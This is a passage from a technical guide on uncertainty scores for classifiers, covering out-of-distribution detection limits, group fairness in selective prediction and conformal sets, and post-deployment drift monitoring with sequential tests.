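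The ensemble raised the AUROC from 0.779 to 0.820 on far outliers, but by less than 0.01 on near outliers. It might do better if its members differed more. On ImageNet, all the networks start from pretrained weights and get only 20 rounds of fine-tuning, so they are probably quite similar. On CIFAR-10, where training starts from random weights, the near-outlier AUROC rose from 0.872 to 0.901.

The credal wrapper uses the same ten networks as the deep ensemble and needs no further training, so anyone who already has an ensemble can easily try it. It records the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class, instead of averaging the members' probabilities. Its epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy possible within those ranges. If one member gives cat and dog probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.5 each, the entropy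 can be anything from 0.47 to 1 bit, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits. Mutual information for the same two members is only 0.15 bits. The wrapper did better than the ensemble's usual score on both kinds of outlier and slightly worse at selective prediction.

Using a single network, the Laplace approximation did as well as the ensemble on outliers, but it was worse than the plain network at ranking errors. Temperature scaling also made the ranking worse, lowering the score from 0.927 to 0.914. Because temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, the drop must come from a worse ordering of the inputs, provided that both scores come from the same trained networks. A developer should therefore check the ranking of errors as well as calibration after temperature scaling. If the ranking is worse, the developer can still use the original probabilities to choose which inputs to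 review.

Evidential and posterior networks did worse than the plain network on all three measures, which fits the earlier doubts about whether their evidence reflects what a network has learned. The posterior network's result may be due more to its set-up than to the method in general. It compressed the features for 1,000 classes into 16 numbers, and on CIFAR-10 it came much closer to the plain network.

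SNGP also trailed on all three, which weakens the case for retraining a network to use it. The settings may matter here too, because Hofman and colleagues let each block of layers stretch distances by a factor of up to 6, and the earlier argument that layers cannot merge different inputs holds only for factors below 1.

The plain network's AUROC on far outliers was 0.779 in this test, compared with 0.852 for softmax in OpenOOD. Both tests used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but they differed in the training method, the uncertainty measure and one of the far-outlier datasets. The gap between the two scores is larger than most of the differences between methods, so a developer can't assume that a figure from either benchmark will hold for another model.

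### Do these scores answer the right question?

Near outliers remain difficult even for the newest methods in these tests. Li and colleagues argue that better scoring formulas won't change this, because scores computed from a classifier don't measure the probability that an input came from a different source. Scores based on logits measure how uncertain the network's choice among the known labels is, and scores based on features measure whether the network's internal description of the input is unusual. Both are often related to that probability.

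In their simplest example, the earlier network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks produced features for dogs that overlapped with those for cats. The network was 95% accurate on its own classes, but the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from those classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

To find out how often this happens in larger networks, Li and colleagues ran an "oracle" test on four networks trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier to tell the features of normal images from those of outliers, then tested it on features left out of training. Unlike real outlier scores, the oracle was trained on examples of the outliers it had to detect, yet it still made mistakes on difficult ones. Li and colleagues treat its shortfall from a perfect AUROC as irreducible error, caused by features that are the same for normal images and outliers.

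The ordinary Mahalanobis distance did considerably worse than the oracle, and the researchers traced much of the difference to irrelevant features. They used the outliers to find the directions in which the features of normal images and outliers vary most, kept between 32 and 256 of them, whichever number worked best, and recalculated the distance using only those directions. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

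A simple calculation shows how irrelevant features can make a distance score much worse at detecting outliers. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, and outliers differ from normal inputs in just one of them, by three standard deviations. The distance along that feature alone separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.97. The distance over all 100 features also includes the random variation in the other 99, which lowers the AUROC to about 0.67.

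Which features are relevant depends on the outliers, so the developer can't just keep the relevant ones. For one of the transformers, using the 32 directions that worked best for one set of outliers made the score worse on textures and on iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are meant to reduce the influence of irrelevant features using normal data alone, but they brought little or no improvement on the transformers.

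Modelling the training data more accurately doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose normal inputs are single numbers spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and outliers are spread around 2 in the same way. A perfect model of the normal inputs gives −1.5 and 1.5 the same density, and scoring inputs by that density separates the groups with an AUROC of 0.86. Using the number itself as the outlier score gives 0.92, although this describes the normal inputs poorly. It works better only because the outliers in this example tend to lie above the normal inputs.

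Li and colleagues also tested adding an extra class for "anything else". They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then recognised bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of unknown classes, but it lowered accuracy by over 10% on shifted images of known classes, because it had trained the network to give low confidence to a wide range of inputs.

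More training data and larger models reduced the oracle's errors only slowly. On near outliers, the largest model tested, a version of DINOv2, still had an irreducible error above 5%, and the best practical score still performed much worse than the oracle.

### How far the argument goes

The oracle test doesn't prove that some outliers are impossible to detect from the features. The oracle is linear, so it can only divide the feature space with a flat boundary. Suppose one class has features near −3, another has features near 3, and the outliers are near 0. No single cut separates the outliers from both classes, but the distance to the nearest class average does. The oracle's error is therefore an estimate of the irreducible error, which could be lower. In the tests by Li and colleagues, though, no practical score did better than the oracle.

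A score can also be useful without measuring exactly the right thing. The AUROC of 0.537 comes from a network with three classes and an unknown class chosen to resemble one of them. A network that has to separate a thousand classes needs a much wider range of features, which are often enough to detect far outliers. ASH reached an AUROC of 0.957 on far outliers in OpenOOD. The argument is strongest for near outliers, where published results are also weakest.

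People who deploy a classifier need to avoid acting on wrong answers, and they may not need to detect outliers as such. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues made this case in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (2023), arguing that researchers should judge confidence and outlier scores by how well they catch a classifier's failures, whatever the cause. In their comparison on that basis, plain softmax confidence was the best method overall.

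The two approaches disagree about shifted inputs that the classifier gets wrong:

| Input | Answer | Right decision when detecting unknown classes | Right decision when detecting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a dog | "dog" | Accept | Accept |
| Painting of a dog | "dog" | Accept | Accept |
| Painting of a dog | "cat" | Accept | Flag |
| Fox | "dog" | Flag | Flag |

From this point of view, some of the evidence against classifier-based scores may be weaker than it first appears. Li and colleagues report that a language model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another did not flag as outliers more than 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI, at the usual threshold. SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have classified many of those examples correctly. Counting them all as missed outliers penalises the model even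 when it handles the change in text correctly.

Judging scores by how well they detect failures does not remove the limit that Li and colleagues found, however. When the three-class network classifies a dog as a cat, that is a failure, but if the dog's features are the same as a real cat's, neither a softmax score nor a distance score can detect it. The network never learned the information needed to tell the two apart. The reply only changes which mistakes count, so that a score is no longer penalized for accepting shifted inputs that the model classifies correctly.

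For most applications, the main result of the test is therefore the error rate among accepted answers, calculated for the mixture of inputs that the developer expects. The separate results for near and far outliers show how much that rate would rise if the mixture changed. These separate results matter more to someone looking for new classes, like the researchers who had to find the Zoom traffic before they could retrain their model on it. A score that mostly flags blurred pictures of known classes is poorly suited to finding new ones, even if every flag prevents a mistake.

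## Checking the scores for bias between groups

An application can meet its target error rate overall but far exceed it for one group of people. Deferring the least confident answers can lower the overall error rate while raising the rate for a small group. Developers therefore need to repeat the earlier checks for each group.

The scores can help to find bias in a model. If a classifier of skin conditions gives much higher outlier scores to photographs of dark skin, its training data probably contained few of them, and a developer can see this before anyone labels the new photographs. But the scores can also be biased. A confidence of 0.9 might mean 90% accuracy for men but only 75% for women. Checking the scores for bias requires labelled cases from every group, and this check should come first because biased scores are a poor tool for finding bias in a model.

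### What to report for each group

With the thresholds set as they will be in use, a developer can compare groups on five measures:

| Measure | What a gap between groups may mean |
|---|---|
| Accuracy before any deferral | The model works less well for one group |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | The model is overconfident for one group |
| Share deferred | One group waits for human review more often |
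| Share flagged as outliers | The training data contained fewer inputs of this kind, or they vary more |
| Error rate among accepted answers | One group suffers more of the mistakes that nobody reviews |

ECE can mislead when comparing groups of different sizes because small bins inflate it. At a confidence of 0.8, a perfectly calibrated model has an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.03 in a bin of 90 cases and 0.10 in a bin of 10, so a small group can appear to have three times the calibration error of a large one by chance. Average confidence minus accuracy does not have this problem, but overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others.

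Every rate for a small group needs an interval. A common choice is the Wilson 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. With 5 errors in 25 cases, it runs from 9% to 39%. With no errors in 30 cases, it still reaches up to 11%, so a clean record in a small group proves little.

In an invented example, an application handles 900 cases from group A and 100 from group B. It defers the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence.

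| | Group A | Group B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before deferral | 45 of 900, or 5.0% (3.8–6.6%) | 20 of 100, or 20.0% (13–29%) | 6.5% |
| Cases deferred | 90, or 10% | 10, or 10% | 10% |
| Errors among the deferred cases | 30 | 1 | 31 |
| Errors among accepted answers | 15 of 810, or 1.9% (1.1–3.0%) | 19 of 90, or 21.1% (14–31%) | 3.8% |

The overall error rate falls from 6.5% to 3.8%, while group B's rises from 20% to 21.1%. That rise could easily be chance, since the two intervals overlap almost completely. A clearer sign of trouble is that deferral caught 67% of group A's errors (52–79%) but only 5% of group B's (1–24%). Picking ten cases from group B at random would have caught two errors on average, so the confidence score did no better than chance for this group. Comparing only the share of cases deferred would have missed the problem, because that share is 10% in both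 groups.

### When deferral makes a group worse off

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found the same pattern in real models. They used five datasets from which a model is likely to learn a shortcut. For example, patients with fluid around the lungs often already have a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. They treated each combination of right answer and shortcut as a separate group, and tracked the group with the lowest accuracy as the model answered fewer inputs.

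| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Accuracy of the worst group as the model answers less |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (portraits) | Blond hair or not | Sex | Falls |
| Waterbirds (photographs) | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Rises at some thresholds and falls at others |
| CheXpert-device (X-rays) | Fluid around the lungs or not | A tube or other support device | Rises at some thresholds and falls at others |
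| CivilComments (online comments) | Toxic or not | A mention of Christianity | Rises at some thresholds and falls at others |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Whether one sentence follows from the other | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. Even on MultiNLI, where accuracy rose in every group, the gap between groups widened. When the model made predictions for only half the inputs, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results to softmax confidence, and slightly worse ones on some datasets.

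The worst groups were usually the smallest. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training portraits in CelebA show blond men, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show waterbirds on land. An audit that split CelebA by sex alone could easily miss the problem, because most of the men are not blond and the model does well on them, so it helps to split each group by the correct label too. In the X-ray data, the worst group is patients with fluid but no tube, who most need a diagnosis because nobody has treated them yet.

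To explain the pattern, Jones and colleagues first convert confidence to a scale on which a probability of 0.5 becomes 0 and one of 0.88 becomes 1. They then give each answer a positive sign if it is right and a negative sign if it is wrong. A confident mistake might be at −2 and a hesitant right answer at 0.3. Setting a threshold of 1 removes everything between −1 and 1, so accuracy afterwards depends only on the two tails. Suppose these signed values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of three groups:

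| Average signed value | Accuracy, all inputs answered | Accuracy, threshold of 1 | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

In the third group, more of the curve lies below −1 than above 1, so raising the threshold increases the share of mistakes among the predictions that are kept. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a large family of symmetric distributions, raising the threshold increases accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and reduces it if accuracy starts below 50%. This matches CelebA, where the worst group started below 50%. The worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device started above 50% but had a long tail of confident mistakes, which the theorem doesn't cover. Group B in the invented example would need a similar tail for its confidence score to be useless at 80% accuracy.

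A group can also benefit from deferral and still get less than its share of the benefit. To measure this, the study compares the models with a hypothetical deferral policy that keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them without regard to group. In the invented example, deferral keeps 34 of the 65 errors and 866 of the 935 right answers. Applying those proportions to both groups would leave group B with an error rate of 12.4% instead of 21.1%. On all five datasets, the real models did worse for the worst group than this hypothetical policy.

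The paper also shows why the policy is hard to match. If every group starts above 50% accuracy, then as the threshold first rises, the model has to defer cases from the worst group faster than cases from the others, by at least the ratio of their error rates. With error rates of 5% for group A and 20% for group B, it would have to defer group B at no less than four times the rate of group A. Equal deferral rates are therefore a poor goal when groups start with unequal accuracy.

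Jones and colleagues then trained new models with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. This made accuracy much more equal between groups before any deferral. Deferral then improved the worst group's accuracy on every dataset about as fast as the imaginary policy did, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The method requires a group label for each training example, which many datasets don't include.

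### What later work adds

In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) ran a similar test on CLIP and models like it, none of them trained on the test datasets. Their confidence score was the gap between the two largest logits. The table shows error rates at thresholds meant to let the model answer 90% and 70% of inputs. "Broad names" means the model chose between "waterbird" and "landbird", and "species names" means it chose among 200 species. NICO++ contains photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings.

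| Model and test | Worst group, 90% | Worst group, 70% | Overall, 90% | Overall, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, Waterbirds, broad names | 57.2% | 60.8% | 27.9% | 24.6% |
| LAION CLIP, Waterbirds, broad names | 73.0% | 78.6% | 37.2% | 34.7% |
| OpenAI CLIP, Waterbirds, species names | 30.6% | 24.0% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| OpenAI CLIP, NICO++ | 18.0% | 6.6% | 11.4% | 3.8% |

The first two rows fit the theorem, since the worst group starts with more wrong answers than right ones and gets worse. With species names, the worst group improves, but only half as fast as the average. On NICO++, its error rate falls by 63% and the overall rate by 67%, so deferral helps the worst group almost as much as it helps overall. The effect that Jones and colleagues found is therefore real but depends on a strong shortcut. Earlier work had already found such shortcuts in their datasets.

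Changing the score can make deferral more even across groups. On Waterbirds with species names, Sahoo and colleagues compared the overall share answered with the share in the least-answered group. The difference was 13 to 22 percentage points when the score was the gap between logits, and 4 to 6 when it was the maximum logit. Switching to the maximum logit also raised the overall error rate by 1.5 to 2.3 points, with no clear change in the worst group's error rate. On NICO++, the same switch raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points.

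Adding random noise to a score can even out deferral between groups, because pure noise treats all groups alike, but noise doesn't detect mistakes. A fairer score should therefore have a lower error rate than the original score with enough noise added to make deferral equally even. The maximum logit failed this test for OpenAI CLIP on NICO++.

The paper describes a check that doesn't depend on any one threshold and needs no labels except group membership. The developer computes the AUROC of the confidence score for ranking members of a group above everyone else. If the AUROC is A and the group makes up a share π of the cases, the share of the group's cases that are answered is lower than the overall share by (1 − π)(0.5 − A), averaged over all levels of coverage. For a group that makes up 10% of cases and has an AUROC of 0.35, the average shortfall is 13.5 percentage points.

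The groups in this study are backgrounds and settings, not people, and Sahoo and colleagues warn against reading the results as evidence about people.

### Why small groups may get more flags

A model has fewer examples to learn from in a small group, which should make its predictions there less certain. For example, if we initially assume that every frequency of a trait is equally likely, and none of the 3 people observed in one group has it, the standard estimate of its frequency in that group is (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20%. If none of 100 people in a second group has it, the estimate is about 1%. The answer "no" then has a confidence of 0.80 in the first group and 0.99 in the second, so a threshold of 0.95 would defer only the answer for the first group.

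In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) argue that a confidence threshold will most often defer predictions for people whose recorded values match few others in the data. This could affect racial groups unevenly. They divided Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, into cells of people with identical values on every recorded variable. Cells of 25 or fewer people contained 37% of the non-white people and 9% of the white people.

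Neural networks don't estimate frequencies cell by cell, however, and may apply the majority's pattern to a small group without becoming less confident, as happened with the blond men in CelebA. A small group can therefore get too many deferrals or too few, depending on whether the model distinguishes its members from the majority.

Group size affects outlier scores more directly. A class average lies close to the majority of the class's training examples, so members of a small group are further from it and more likely to be flagged. Their nearest-neighbour distances are also larger, because a small group's examples are usually further apart.

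Livanos and Davidson (2024), in *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, tested this on about 63,000 photographs of faces from CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which covers a wider range of public figures. The photographs had 111 descriptive tags, such as "beard". They used two detectors trained without class labels. An autoencoder compresses and then reconstructs each image, and flags those it reconstructs badly. Deep SVDD maps all images towards one central point and flags those that end up far from it. For each tag, they compared how often the detector flagged people with it and people without it, and divided the higher rate by the lower. A ratio of 1 means the detector flagged both groups at the same rate.

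| Tag | Autoencoder, CelebA | Deep SVDD, CelebA | Autoencoder, LFW | Deep SVDD, LFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beard | 3.24 | 1.27 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Grey hair | 1.05 | 2.45 | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| Senior | No such tag | No such tag | 1.80 | 1.00 |

The detectors treated most groups about equally, with more than 70% of the ratios below 1.2. Fewer than 2% of the groups got unequal treatment from both detectors on both datasets, and a large gap usually appeared with only one combination of detector and dataset. For example, older people had a ratio of 1.80 with one detector and no gap with the other.

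Livanos and Davidson expected small groups to be hard to compress and therefore flagged more often. Group size and compressibility correlated with unequal flagging, but the results didn't support this causal explanation. The tags are also unreliable. In a figure from earlier work on CelebA, 20 of the 32 most unusual faces are tagged "male", compared with 11 of the 32 most typical ones, but the tag is wrong for a whole row of the unusual faces.

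*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) also compares groups by age and sex, using prediction sets, which grow when a model is uncertain. In one test, CLIP chose among 20 occupations for people in photographs, and its accuracy differed by up to 22 percentage points between age groups. A single threshold was used for everyone, with the aim that 90% of sets would contain the right occupation. The share that did differed by 11 points between age groups, while average set size differed by at most 0.75 labels, so the sets did not grow enough to make up for the lower accuracy. In a test on recognising emotions from speech, accuracy differed by 8 points between male and female speakers, but average set size differed by only 0.07 labels.

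Uncertainty therefore rose too little in these cases, whereas the usual worry is that it rises too much for small groups. Neither study tested the outlier score of an ordinary classifier or compared hospitals. Because the results varied so much between detectors, developers need to measure what share of each group their own score flags, using groups that matter for their application.

### Biased labels

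Both scores can look perfect even when the model repeats a bias in its training labels. Suppose 30% of women with a certain pattern of symptoms have a disease, but doctors rarely test them for it, so only 3% have a diagnosis on record. A model trained on these records will learn to predict "healthy" with 0.97 confidence. The outlier score will be low because the women's symptoms are common in the training data. An ensemble won't reveal the bias, because its members are all trained on the same records and will agree.

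The group-wise checks above will also miss the problem if the test labels come from the same records. Measured against those labels, the model is right 97% of the time and perfectly calibrated for women, but its true accuracy on these patients is 70%. With a threshold of 0.95, the application would accept all of the model's answers for them.

Wrong labels can also make a model look worse than it is. With group DRO, accuracy in two MultiNLI groups fell at the highest confidence thresholds. Jones and colleagues inspected the 20 highest-confidence examples from these groups and found that 17 had the wrong label. A sudden drop in accuracy among the most confident answers is therefore a good reason to check the labels before concluding that the confidence score is at fault.

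To detect biased labels, a developer needs evidence from outside the process that produced them. In the medical example, doctors could test a random sample of patients, whatever their symptoms. A hospital could also follow patients over time and count later diagnoses. Either takes much more work than computing a score. For some decisions, such as hiring, the true outcome doesn't exist for everyone, because rejected applicants never do the job.

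### Changing calibration, thresholds and deferral

Calibrating each group separately, for example by fitting a temperature for each, corrects confidence that is too high for one group but not for another. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (2024) includes a short proof that if confidence is calibrated, answers accepted above a threshold have an accuracy of at least that threshold. This is because their accuracy is the average of their confidences, which are all above the threshold. If confidence is calibrated within each group, the guarantee holds for each group.

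Calibrating confidence within each group has the drawback of deferring more cases. In group B of the invented example, confidence carries no information about which answers are right, so a calibrated confidence would be about 0.8 for everyone. With a threshold of 0.95, the application would defer all 100 cases in that group. The total number of reviews would rise from 100 to 190, and people in group B would never get an automatic answer. Calibration also needs enough labelled cases in every group.

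Separate thresholds can also equalise the share answered. The example shows why this isn't enough, because the application already answers 90% of both groups.

The method in *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) lets the developer choose the share of cases in each group that the model answers rather than defers. It then aims for the lowest error rate at which the model gives a positive prediction equally often in every group, counting only the cases it answers. It works with any trained two-class model that outputs probabilities and needs only unlabelled cases from each group to adjust the decisions.

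The best rule gives each group a band of probabilities within which the model abstains. The model outputs "yes" above the band and "no" below it. The fairness rule sets the band's position, and the width depends on both that rule and the deferral limits. For example, the band might run from 0.45 to 0.60 for group A and from 0.35 to 0.50 for group B. A case with a probability of 0.52 would then go to a reviewer if it came from group A and get a "yes" if it came from group B.

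Equalizing the rate of "yes" predictions across groups usually reduces accuracy. In experiments on datasets including Adult, Schreuder and Chzhen found that moderate deferral can recover the lost accuracy. But the method requires each person's group at the moment of decision, and rules against treating people differently by group may forbid using that information. Equal rates of "yes" also don't mean equal error rates, and may be the wrong aim in medicine if a disease is really more common in one group. The guarantee covers only the cases the model decides, so the outcome also depends on how fairly the reviewers treat the rest, as Schreuder and Chzhen warn.

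O'Neill and Costello propose a classifier for tables of categories that defers for a different reason. It abstains only when the data rule out both answers, as when exactly 50 of 100 identical people have the trait. For small cells, it uses data from the larger groups they belong to, so people in those cells don't face extra deferrals just because data about them is scarce. If a small cell differs from the larger group, though, its members may get a wrong answer instead of a review. In a paper still under review, they report that their classifier is more accurate than ordinary classifiers on the cases it answers.

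An institution could also use uncertainty as an excuse to defer people it would rather not serve, as *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns. Recording how long reviews take and how they end for each group makes this easier to spot.

### When people use prediction sets

The usual fairness remedy in conformal prediction is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group, so that the prediction sets contain the right label equally often for every group. The literature calls this equalized coverage, though "coverage" here does not mean the share of inputs answered. Cresswell and colleagues tested whether equalized coverage makes decisions fairer when people use the sets.

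The experiment had 600 participants, recruited online, with 200 for each of three tasks. They guessed occupations from photographs, occupations from written biographies, or emotions from speech. In each task, a quarter of the participants worked without help. The others saw prediction sets made with one shared threshold, with a separate threshold for each group, or with a third method that fixes the average set size. Each person answered 50 questions.

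The study calculated how much the sets raised the odds of a right answer for each group, then divided the largest increase by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means that every group benefited equally.

| Task and groups | Threshold | Gap in sets containing the right label | Gap in average set size | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | Shared | 11.4 points | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs, by age | Per group | 2.6 points | 3.16 | 1.51 |
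| Biographies, by sex | Shared | 2.7 points | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies, by sex | Per group | 0.0 points | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Speech, by sex | Shared | 3.9 points | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Speech, by sex | Per group | 0.6 points | 0.71 | 1.28 |

Using a separate threshold for each group made the sets equally reliable but the benefits less equal on all three tasks. The sets for a hard group have to list more labels to contain the right one as often, and a longer list helps people less. With per-group thresholds, the odds of a right answer rose by 37% for photographs of younger people and fell by 9% for photographs of older people. The fall is not statistically significant, and some of the other differences are also uncertain.

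Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for sets of equal average size. The biographies are an exception in their own data. The method that fixes average set size produced sets of almost identical size for men and women (a gap of 0.01), yet its ratio of benefits was 1.34, the highest for that task.

*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to five conformal methods and a fourth dataset, using language models in place of people. In all four datasets, benefits tended to be more equal between groups when the gaps in set size were smaller, but less equal when the gaps in reliability were smaller. On the three original tasks, the language models ranked shared and per-group thresholds in the same order as the human participants had, but the gaps in benefit differed a lot. On the speech task with per-group thresholds, one group benefited 28% more than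 the other with human participants and 79% more with the language model. The two studies also share authors, so independent trials with people would add more than further simulations.

The study recommends grouping labels of similar difficulty and setting one threshold for each group of labels. This doesn't require knowing anyone's age or sex, but it gave slightly larger sets than a shared threshold on three of the four datasets.

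Other fairness rules for prediction sets have a similar drawback. *FedCF* (2025) reports that stricter limits on the differences between groups increase average set size. Equal set sizes can also mean that the sets for a hard group leave out the right label more often, which matters if people trust the stated 90%. And if one group's inputs are more ambiguous, for example because a clinic has an older scanner, large sets may be unavoidable, as *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) argues. Shrinking the sets would hide this ambiguity, which a better scanner would reduce.

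## Monitoring the scores after deployment

Checking accuracy, calibration and bias requires labelled cases, but labels often arrive late or never once a model is in use. A bank, for example, may wait years to find out whether a borrower repaid. Confidence and outlier scores come with every prediction, so a developer can track them for signs that the inputs have changed. Tracking detects many such changes, but a shift in the scores does not prove that the model has become less accurate, and accuracy can fall sharply while every score stays the same.

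### From single scores to a stream

The number of inputs flagged in a day is more useful than a single high outlier score, which means little because some normal inputs get one too. Suppose an application receives 1,000 inputs a day and flags 5% of normal ones, so a normal day brings about 50 flags. If the inputs are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7. A day with 80 flags is then more than four standard deviations above normal, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

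A small number of outliers can cause this. If the threshold flags 80% of them, 40 outliers in the day's 1,000 inputs would add 32 flags to the 48 from normal inputs. Most of the 80 flags would still be false alarms, but the total would be strong evidence of a change.

Mean confidence is also worth tracking, because blurred or dark photographs may lower confidence without raising many outlier scores. The third quantity is the whole distribution of scores, compared with a reference period. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic does this by finding the cutoff at which the two distributions differ most. If 20% of confidences were below 0.8 in the reference period and 27% are today, the gap at that cutoff is 0.07. The table shows an invented day, compared with a reference period of 10,000 inputs:

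| Quantity | Reference | Today | Normal variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 5.0% | 8.0% | Standard deviation of 0.7 points |
| Mean confidence | 0.900 | 0.880 | Standard deviation of 0.005 |
| KS statistic | – | 0.07 | Below 0.045 on 95% of days |

The KS statistic can detect changes that don't affect the mean. For example, if all confidences were near 0.90 and now half are near 0.82 and half near 0.98, the mean is the same, but the KS statistic is about 0.5.

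The reference scores should come from a period of normal use, or at least from data the network did not train on, since networks are usually more confident on their training examples. The reference period should also cover the usual cycles. If a clinic sees mostly children on Wednesdays, a reference period without Wednesdays will cause an alarm every week.

These calculations all assume independent inputs. Suppose instead that the 1,000 inputs are ten nearly identical images from each of 100 patients, and that the threshold flags either all ten of a patient's images or none. The average is still 50 flags, but the standard deviation rises from 7 to 22, so a day with 80 flags is not unusual. Counting patients instead of images solves this problem.

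### Tests for repeated use

A test with a 5% false alarm rate is designed for a single use. A developer who runs it every day for a month has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm, and can expect about 18 in a year. A stricter limit causes fewer false alarms but can miss small changes that last for weeks.

Sequential tests solve this by accumulating evidence over time. The paper *WATCH* (2025) traces them to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in 1945. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) compares the modern version to a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and places bets that are fair as long as nothing has changed. If the wealth grows large, something has probably changed.

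For example, the gambler might bet that the share of flagged inputs has risen from 5% to 8%. Each flagged input multiplies the wealth by 0.08/0.05, or 1.6, and each other input multiplies it by 0.92/0.95, or about 0.97. If the true share is still 5%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, however long the monitoring lasts.

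A day with 80 flags multiplies the wealth by about 3,200, and a day with 50 divides it by about 1,100. After a normal week, the wealth is so low that it would take a week of 80 flags a day to raise an alarm. A common remedy is to reset the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. False alarms then occur eventually, but the average number of inputs before one is at least as large as the wealth required for an alarm. With 1,000 inputs a day, a threshold of 365,000 gives an average of at least a year before a false alarm. Two days with 80 flags each would still reach that threshold.

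The bet is only fair if the normal rate is 5%. Conformal martingales don't need a known rate, because they rank each new score among all the scores so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The gambler bets that high ranks will become more common. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) states that if the inputs are independent and come from one distribution, the chance of an alarm is at most the level the developer chose. Groups of nearly identical images break the independence assumption here too.

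Ranking each new score against all earlier ones can hide a shift, a problem that *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* calls contamination. Scores from after the shift join the pool, and later ones look normal beside them. If the pool holds 1,000 scores when the shift begins and gains 1,000 a day, two thirds of it comes from after the shift within two days. A slow or faint shift may therefore never raise an alarm.

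Comparing every new score with one fixed reference set avoids contamination but weakens the guarantee. If the scores in that set happen to be slightly low, new ones will rank slightly too high indefinitely, and the gambler can profit from that error even though nothing has changed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses a fixed set and acknowledges that its false alarm rate is unproven. One of its checks draws the test streams from the same 500 reference scores, so it can't reveal this error.

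### Estimating accuracy without labels

A change in the scores may or may not come with a change in accuracy, so several methods estimate accuracy from the scores. The simplest estimate is the mean confidence. If today's answers have an average confidence of 0.88, the estimated accuracy is 88%. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* shows that this estimate is unbiased under certain general assumptions. The main requirement is that the confidence scores are calibrated on the new inputs. After a shift they often aren't, as in the earlier example of night-time photographs.

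Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence, which does not require calibrated confidence:

1. Measure accuracy on labelled data from before deployment.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of those cases with higher confidence equals the accuracy.
3. Estimate accuracy on new data as the share of inputs with confidence above the same threshold.

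In the ten-case table used for the risk-coverage curve, seven answers were right, and seven had a confidence above 0.80. If 55% of new inputs have a confidence above 0.80, the estimated accuracy is 55%. Mean confidence overestimated accuracy even on the original ten cases, where it was 0.845 and accuracy was 70%.

The method's estimate is accurate when there are as many wrong answers above the threshold as right answers below it. In the example, one of the seven confident answers was wrong and one of the three others was right. The method relies on these errors continuing to cancel on new data. Garg and colleagues report that its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods in tests on corrupted images, newly collected photographs and new subgroups of known classes.

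NannyML, an open-source monitoring library, can also estimate measures other than accuracy. Its *Confidence-based Performance Estimation (CBPE)* describes the method, which counts each probability as a fraction of a right or wrong answer. Suppose a model gives four patients probabilities of disease of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and predicts disease for the first two. The expected number of correct disease predictions is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, out of two. The expected number of patients with the disease is the sum of all four probabilities, 2.1. The model's estimated precision is therefore 1.7/2, or 85%, and its estimated recall, the share of patients with the disease that it finds, is 1.7/2.1, or 81%. For accuracy, CBPE gives the same result as mean confidence, here 82.5%.

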